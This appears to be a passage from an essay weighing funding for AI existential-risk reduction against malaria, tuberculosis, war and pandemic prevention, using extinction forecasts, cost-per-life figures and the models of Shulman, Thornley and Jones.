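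If the risk of a war between great powers is 1% a year and rivalry over AI doubles it, the chance of such a war during an eight-year wait for superintelligence would rise from about 8% to 15%. Nobody knows the true figures, but anyone who expects a breakthrough soon has more reason to work on preventing war in the meantime. A large enough war might also destroy the chip factories and laboratories that the breakthrough depends on.

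### Enlightenment first, or both at once

Aaronson ended his post by suggesting that people bring the Enlightenment to the 98% of the world that "still hasn't gotten the message" before they try to upload their brains. Several readers objected to this order. The economist James Miller thought that changing the beliefs of 98% of humanity without force might be harder than reaching a singularity, especially since many governments and religions would resist. Another reader asked whether the same reasoning would rule out all research while people are dying of hunger a few miles away. The reader's example was the study of how computers process language, which later produced chatbots. Aaronson answered that he sees basic science as a central part of the Enlightenment, or at least tells himself so in moments of doubt.

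Mitchell Porter gave the best reply. He didn't think humanity could wait until everybody was well off before dealing with very advanced technology. He wrote that division of labour was "both possible and necessary", and that each person should ask what matters most and where they are best equipped to contribute. Aaronson had already argued something similar, that a few people should study the singularity so that the rest don't have to. They disagreed mainly about how many people should study it.

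Companies are already building AI without waiting for Enlightenment values to become universal, so the idea of doing one thing first no longer applies. But Aaronson made a better point in his reply to Miller, which doesn't depend on order. He thought that if more people absorbed Enlightenment values, people would be more likely to apply new technology "to sane ends". Rethink Priorities' worries about repressive governments support him. The same AI system might help an honest tax office fund hospitals and help a dictator find his critics, so work on institutions affects whether a breakthrough solves anything.

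### Whether talk of distant risk draws attention away

Two tasks can run in parallel only if one doesn't take too much attention and money from the other. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes this appeal and disputes it. The editors were concerned about harms from AI itself, such as biased decisions, fake pornography and lost jobs. Their worry is easier to test than Nordmann's broader one, that speculation uses up the concern available for problems of every kind.

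*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the complaint that talk of extinction from AI distracts people from present harms. In one version, the talk creates hype and investment, which then cause the distraction. Each step needs evidence. ChatGPT's success explains the investment more simply, and may have caused the talk of extinction as well. Technology executives who ask to regulate themselves might well distract people from present harms, but they could do that without mentioning extinction.

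The best experimental test is by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much impact they would have.

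| Effect of reading about catastrophic risk | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000 people) | June (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's perceived ability to cause catastrophe, 1–5 scale | +0.28 | not comparable | +0.25 |
| AI's perceived ability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 scale | +0.18 | not comparable | +0.12 (weak evidence) |
| Perceived impact of immediate harms, 1–10 scale | not measured | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (no clear effect) |

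Reading about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe and, if anything, slightly more about what AI might do now. Only the fall of 0.42 points in May looks like distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few would probably have looked significant by luck. After they corrected for this, the May result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and it did not reappear in the larger June experiment. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

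This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't immediately make people care less about AI's present harms. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, or about opinion after 2024. Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems, according to the University of Zurich. The experiments also provide little evidence about concern for war, poverty or climate change. Hoes and Gilardi asked how important people thought other social issues were. The answers would help to test Nordmann's complaint, but the article's main text doesn't report them.

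Attitudes also can't show where money goes. A person can worry about two things at once, but a foundation can't give the same dollar to two causes, and a parliament that works on one bill has less time for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Finding out would require tracking grants, jobs and legislative time, and estimating where they would have gone if nobody had talked about extinction.

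Warnings of extinction from AI have probably not drawn much of the general public away from other problems. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work on public campaigns about AI, found that messages about extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If the warnings have diverted resources, they more likely did so by persuading a small number of donors, researchers and officials, whom a survey of the general public would miss.

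## Comparing spending on AI risk with spending on present problems

Donors and officials choosing between AI safety and present problems can look up how many people those problems kill and roughly what it costs to save a life, but not how much a dollar spent on AI safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe.

### Deaths, and the price of preventing one

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research group, recorded 244,600 deaths from organised violence in 2025, up from 187,000 in 2024, according to Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026). Most of the rise came from Sudan. About 76,500 people, more than five times as many as the year before, died in one-sided violence, meaning attacks on civilians by governments or armed groups, according to Gunnarsson (2026) in *UCDP*. Another 14,500 died in fights between groups such as drug cartels, which leaves about 153,600 deaths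 in conflicts that involved a state. Our World in Data's *Deaths in armed conflicts by region* (2026) explains that the Uppsala figures are best estimates, published alongside higher and lower ones, and that they count people killed by the fighting but not those who starve or fall ill because of a war.

Tuberculosis kills far more people than war does. allAfrica's *Tuberculose* (2026) reports that the World Health Organization (WHO) put the toll at 1.13 million in 2025, 4% lower than in 2024. Malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, according to CIDRAP's *WHO celebrates progress against malaria, but warns that hurdles remain*. WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) estimates that prevention averted a million malaria deaths that year.

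Deaths from climate change are estimated rather than counted, because a death certificate can't show whether a heatwave would have happened without climate change. WHO has long projected about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat.

| Cause | Deaths a year | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 1,130,000 | WHO estimate for 2025 |
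| Malaria | 610,000 | WHO estimate for 2024 |
| Armed conflict | 244,600 | Uppsala's best estimate for 2025 |
| Climate change | 250,000 | WHO projection for 2030–2050, partly overlapping with malaria |

The first three add up to about two million deaths a year.

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated in July 2025 that aid for health would fall by 21% in one year, from $49.6 billion to $39.1 billion, mainly because of American cuts. Tuberculosis programmes have coped better than that figure suggests. Nigerian Tribune's *10.6 million people develop TB, 1.1 million die globally in 2025* (2026) reports that affected countries raised their own spending by 14%, to $5.6 billion, "partly offsetting a similar decline in international financing". In dollars, the increase was evidently larger than the cut, since allAfrica reports that total funding rose from $6 billion to $6.6 billion.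 But the countries that raised their spending may not be the ones that lost aid, and total funding is still far below the 2027 target of $22 billion a year.

GiveWell estimates that the charities it recommends most highly save a life for roughly $3,000 to $5,500. For bednets, the estimate starts from randomised trials in which treated nets cut child deaths by about a sixth. GiveWell then adjusts for local death rates, unused nets and what governments would have paid for anyway. These adjustments involve judgement, but the estimate is based on deaths that researchers counted. We can use $5,000 as a round figure for comparison.

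### What the world spends on AI safety

No official body publishes a total for AI safety spending. 80,000 Hours put spending on reducing catastrophic risks from AI at about $50 million in 2020, and it has certainly grown since. Public funding has been modest, with the US National Science Foundation offering $20 million in grants for AI safety research in 2023.

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post written with AI help, makes the often-repeated claim that AI safety gets less than a thousandth of the funding it should. "OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The post puts the right amount for the United States at between $290 billion and $1.5 trillion a year. If the shortfall is more than a thousandfold, current spending is below $290 million a year by the lower figure, or below $1.5 billion by the higher one.

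A few hundred million dollars a year is only a rough guess at spending on AI risk. It leaves out most of what AI companies spend on safety, which is hard to separate from the cost of making a product that works. Even several times that amount would be less than the $6.6 billion available to poorer countries for tuberculosis.

### How likely people think extinction is

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record on short-term questions) spent months trying, mostly without success, to change one another's minds about the risks to humanity. At the end, the median specialist gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%.

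The institute later checked the tournament's short-term forecasts and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters' low figure less, though someone who misjudges how fast AI will improve can still be right about whether it will kill everyone.

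Surveys of AI researchers produce higher numbers. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 people who had published in leading AI outlets. Their median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. This sensitivity to wording is a reason for caution, since small changes to the questions in an earlier survey had changed researchers' answers implausibly.

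Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. This combines a 50% chance of AGI by 2120 with a 20% chance that it would end in disaster. His figure for engineered pandemics was about 3%, and for nuclear war and climate change about 0.1% each. The last two look low because his definition excludes any disaster that humanity eventually recovers from, even after thousands of years. He put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war itself at 5%.

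Aaronson has given a figure of 2%. In December 2023 he said he had used "a rigorous Bayesian methodology", in which he took the geometric mean of what his friends who worry about AI would consider sane (about 50%) and what all his other friends would (about 0.1%), so that both groups would sneer at him equally. The geometric mean is the square root of the product, √(0.5 × 0.001), or 2.2%, whereas an ordinary average would have been 25%. He was joking about the method, but there is little evidence on which anyone could base an estimate.

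His 2% also covers only the classic scenario of an AI that destroys humanity while pursuing some goal of its own. He thought a catastrophe in which AI plays some part was much more likely, because he expects AI to be involved in nearly everything. The computer scientist Ernie Davis, commenting on the same post, put the chance that AI would be the main cause of an apocalypse in the next 200 years below 1%, but added that his own predictions weren't worth much.

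The next table converts these estimates into average deaths per year. The calculation assumes that each catastrophe would kill all eight billion people and that the risk is spread evenly over the period each estimate covers, or over a century if the estimate has no deadline.

| Estimate | Chance | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 390,000 |
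| Aaronson, classic AI scenario | 2% | 1.6 million |
| Specialists, extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | 3.1 million |
| AI researchers, lower median | 5% | 4 million |
| Ord, AI | 10% | 8 million |
| Ord, engineered pandemics | 3% | 2.4 million |
| Ord, nuclear war or climate change (each) | 0.1% | 80,000 |

Ord's figures and the researchers' include disasters that would leave many people alive, so the expected deaths calculated from them are too high. Still, most of these estimates put expected deaths from AI in the same range as deaths from tuberculosis, malaria and war combined. That makes AI more than a minor problem even at Aaronson's 2%, though even a 10% risk wouldn't make two million deaths a year trivial.

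### Breaking even on people alive now

Comparing what an extra $1 billion would achieve against AI risk and against present problems is a better guide to where the next dollar should go than comparing the size of the problems. It also requires no assumption about the astronomical numbers of people who might live later.

At $5,000 a life, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. To match that, an AI safety programme of the same cost has to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills eight billion people by

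200,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.000025

That is 0.0025 percentage points, or one chance in 40,000. Whether a programme can do this depends on how large the risk is and what share of it the programme removes. The table gives the expected number of lives saved by $1 billion.

| Chance of the catastrophe | Programme removes 1% of it | 0.1% | 0.01% | Share needed to match 200,000 lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
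| 10% | 8 million | 800,000 | 80,000 | 0.025% |
| 2% | 1.6 million | 160,000 | 16,000 | 0.125% |
| 0.38% | 304,000 | 30,400 | 3,040 | 0.66% |
| 0.1% | 80,000 | 8,000 | 800 | 2.5% |

If the chance of the catastrophe is below 0.0025%, even a programme that eliminated the risk would do less good than bednets. Hardly anyone who has studied the question thinks the chance is that low.

Some of the simplifications favour AI work. Counting years of life instead of lives raises the threshold from 0.0025 to about 0.0038 percentage points, because a child who dies of malaria loses about 60 years, while the average person alive today would lose about 40. The threshold rises further if the catastrophe is decades away, because many people alive now will have died of something else by then. If six billion of them are still living, with an average of 25 years left, the threshold is 0.008 points, about three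 times the original figure.

A factor of three matters little compared with the uncertainty about what share of the risk a programme would remove. Ord's estimate of the risk is 26 times the superforecasters', but both come from people who considered a defined question. For the share, there is no adequate survey, and no record of success or failure because no such catastrophe has happened. Researchers can show that a technique makes today's models behave better in tests, but they can't run a controlled trial to measure how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe.

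Someone estimating the share of the risk that the programme would remove might assume that research could prevent half of the risk, that the programme has a 5% chance of finding the answer, that companies have a 50% chance of using it, and that there is a 10% chance that nobody else would have found it in time. Multiplying these gives 0.125%, which is exactly enough to match bednets if the risk is 2%. If the chance that nobody else would have found the answer in time is 1% instead of 10%, the programme does a tenth as much good as bednets. No available evidence would show which of these two numbers is closer to the truth.

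The share of the risk removed can also be negative, because safety research may bring more dangerous systems sooner. A programme that removed 0.125% of the risk but added back 0.1% in this way would lose four-fifths of its value. Bednets have side effects too, but nobody seriously doubts that they reduce malaria.

### A cost-benefit test for governments

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if they give no weight to future generations. They apply the method that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution rules.

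They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates of a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war over a century. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%, which is equivalent to 1.85% per decade. An American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is then about 1%, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

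They propose a decade of measures that would cost less than $400 billion. Their itemised total is about $320 billion:

- $176 billion for the pandemic defences in the Biden administration's 2023 budget request, such as prototype vaccines and better protective equipment
- $122 billion for a network that monitors wastewater and waterways for new pathogens
- up to $10 billion for reducing the risk of nuclear war
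- up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance
- just under $1 billion for enforcing the treaty that bans biological weapons.

Shulman and Thornley assume that all of this together would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. That would save 181,500 American lives on average (0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million). The Department of Transportation's lowest value for preventing one death is $7 million, so the benefit is $1.27 trillion. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year makes it worth $646 billion today, which is still well over the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley consider a 0.5-point reduction and a lower discount rate more realistic, and under those assumptions the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

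Their conclusion depends almost entirely on the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which they defend only briefly. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, which they call "a low bar". That sounds achievable if the risk is 1.85% per decade, because the measures would have to remove only about a twentieth of it, but at 0.2% per decade they would have to remove half. Some scientists also doubt that smoke from burning cities would cause a famine large enough to make nuclear war a global catastrophe by this definition.

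The test also compares these measures only with other spending on American safety. On the cautious assumption, $400 billion prevents at least five million deaths worldwide, at a cost of up to $80,000 each. With a cut of 0.5 points, the cost is up to $16,000 each. Both are excellent value for a government that pays $7 million to prevent one death on its roads, but preventing a death with bednets is cheaper. A donor who counts every life equally therefore can't use this result to justify moving money from malaria prevention to the whole package.

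The AI part of the package might do better, since it is only about 3% of the itemised cost. To match bednets, $10 billion spent on it would have to cut the risk of everyone dying by 0.025 percentage points, a quarter of the reduction that Shulman and Thornley assume for all the measures together. They don't say how much of that reduction they expect from AI work.

Shulman and Thornley also warn against asking governments for more than this kind of test allows. A government that gave overwhelming weight to people who might never exist would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in risk, and would lose the next election. They think a policy justified only by its benefits to people alive today would reduce the risk by almost as much.

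### Jones's model of AI spending

Charles Jones asks how much of its income a country should spend on reducing the risk from AI, assuming that somebody will build it. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP, mostly by staying at home, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as high. He accepts that the comparison has limits and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

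In his basic calculation, a life is worth $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head ($85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is over 5% of GDP a year. This is the value of removing the whole risk, so the amount people should spend depends on how much of the risk the money removes.

In Jones's model, a person divides their income between consumption and safety until the danger arrives, all at once, after ten years. In the baseline case the risk starts at 1%, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP removes half of the removable part, and each further year's GDP removes half of what is left:

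remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^g

where g is total spending, measured in years of GDP. Jones reports the following results.

| Case | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
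| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

He then ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. In 65% of the simulations it was at least 1%, and in 33% it was zero, usually because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

These results, from the March 2025 version, appear too high by Jones's own standards. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each person about $134,000. In the model, this lowers the risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The likely cause is a mismatch of units, since the formula measures the value of life in years of income but spending as a share of a ten-year period. If both are measured in years, the first dollar of spending in the baseline case buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the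 best amount to spend is zero.

Spending on AI safety could still be worthwhile. If the risk over the decade were 5%, the first dollar would buy about two dollars' worth of safety. The same would be true at a 1% risk if spending were five times as effective as the baseline, which is itself a guess. Early spending may also work much better than the formula implies, because the cheapest and most useful research usually comes first.

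Jones's baseline guess is much more pessimistic than Greaves and MacAskill's guess that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes. In Jones's baseline, the first billion dollars removes about 0.0012% of the risk, some 800 times less. If Jones's figure were right, $1 billion would save fewer than 1,000 lives worldwide on average, and spending it on bednets would save over 200 times as many. Neither guess is based on data. A donor choosing between AI safety and malaria prevention would learn more from narrowing the gap between these guesses than from any further survey about the chance of extinction.

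It is also hard to see how the field could use such sums. One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year. In 2025, Stephen McAleese counted about 1,100 staff at organisations working on AI safety, so each would have to spend over $260 million a year. Most of the money would have to go on something other than researchers' salaries. In the pandemic, the 4% was mostly lost economic activity, and the closest equivalent for AI would be releasing systems more slowly and giving up the income they would have earned.

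### When a few specialists are enough

In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), Aaronson applied comparative advantage to people rather than money. He wrote that there was "relatively little worth saying about the Singularity" and that others were already saying it well, so a few specialists were enough.

In economics, comparative advantage determines who does which job. Suppose Ana could produce ten useful results a year in AI safety or five in malaria research, and Ben could produce two or four. Ana is better at both, but she gives up two AI results for each malaria result, while Ben gives up only half of one. She should therefore work on AI and he should work on malaria. This reasoning doesn't show how many people like Ana the field of AI safety needs.

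Aaronson relied on diminishing returns, the tendency of each extra person or dollar to achieve less than the one before. People often assume that each doubling of a field's resources does the same amount of good, which makes the value of an extra dollar inversely proportional to the money already there. If malaria prevention gets $4 billion a year and AI safety gets $300 million, an extra dollar does more good in AI safety if doubling the AI safety budget would do more than 7.5% as much good as doubling the malaria budget.

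This is why people who compare causes care about neglectedness, meaning how little others are doing. But neglect can also be a sign that there is nothing useful to fund. AI safety was a tiny field in 2008, and Aaronson thought this was roughly why. Neglectedness can also change quickly. When a government withdraws from a malaria programme that works, the next donor's dollar may pay for nets that nobody else would have bought, and so do more good than it would have a year earlier.

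Both of Aaronson's premises have changed since 2008. There is now much more worth saying about AI risk, as his move to OpenAI suggests, but many more people are saying it. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people worked directly on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2022. McAleese's figure of 1,100 suggests that the field nearly tripled in three years, though the two counts may not cover the same jobs. If returns diminish as described above, one more person now adds about a third of what they would have added in 2022, unless the number of useful projects has grown as fast.

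The argument still works for most people. With 1,100 specialists, about one person in seven million works on the problem. A field a hundred times larger would still need only one in 70,000, leaving nearly everybody free to work on war, disease and climate change. The argument is a weaker reason for any particular computer scientist to stay out of the field, because the group best placed to help is small and many of its members already have other jobs.

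### Splitting a budget between worldviews

Diminishing returns are a good reason for a large funder not to give everything to one cause. Suppose a foundation has $100 million and thinks that doubling its AI budget would always do three times as much good as doubling its malaria budget. It would do the most good by giving $75 million to AI and $25 million to malaria.

That method breaks down if the foundation takes astronomical stakes literally. If doubling the AI budget were worth a million times as much, malaria would get about $100. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, chose a different approach, which Holden Karnofsky described in 2016 as worldview diversification. The funder first divides its money between worldviews, such as one that gives most weight to people alive now and one that gives most weight to the far future. It bases the shares largely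 on how plausible it finds each view, then looks for the best grants within each share. This prevents a worldview from getting all the money just because it implies that its preferred grants have enormous value.

A funder that takes this approach keeps staff in several fields, so it can move quickly if the evidence changes, and it is less exposed to one bad estimate. But nobody can say exactly what the shares should be. The approach can also miss gains that supporters of both views would welcome. If AI grants were unusually good one year and malaria grants the next, both sides might do better by lending each other money.

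Splitting the budget is appealing when one of the main numbers is uncertain by a factor of several hundred. A foundation that funded only malaria programs would miss a great opportunity if Greaves and MacAskill's guess is right. If Jones's is right, funding only AI safety would mean letting hundreds of thousands of people die for very little benefit.

### Work that counts on both sides

Some measures are worth paying for on either view. Most of Shulman and Thornley's package is protection against pandemics, and they show that this protection would pay for itself even if no pandemic worse than Covid-19 ever happened. Covid cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, so lowering the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than these measures cost. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, a risk of 1% a year,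 so the measures would have to cut that risk by about a fifth to be worth their cost.

This argument doesn't require forecasting anything unprecedented, but it depends on counting economic losses as well as deaths. Covid killed more than seven million people worldwide, so removing a fifth of a 1% yearly risk of a similar pandemic would save an average of about 14,000 lives a year, at over $2 million each. The spending would also help protect against something worse, including a virus designed with the help of AI, because masks and wastewater monitoring work regardless of where a virus came from.

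War between great powers is the other clear case. Uppsala counted eight conflicts between states in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Shulman and Thornley collected estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war between the United States and Russia, which range from 0.02% (for a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis) to 0.5%. They expect such a war to kill billions of people, mostly through famine. Even a 0.02% yearly chance of one billion deaths averages 200,000 deaths a year, close to the death toll of all the world's conflicts in 2025.

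Shulman and Thornley's list of ways to reduce the risk of nuclear war includes taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert, giving international inspectors more capacity, and agreeing to keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. If a nuclear war would kill five billion people, $10 billion of such work would have to lower the chance of one by 0.04 percentage points over a decade to match bednets in expected lives saved. That is about 1% of the total risk if the annual risk is 0.38%, another of the estimates they cite, but a fifth of it if the annual risk is 0.02%, which would be much harder to achieve. They also acknowledge that experts disagree about whether particular measures would help at all.
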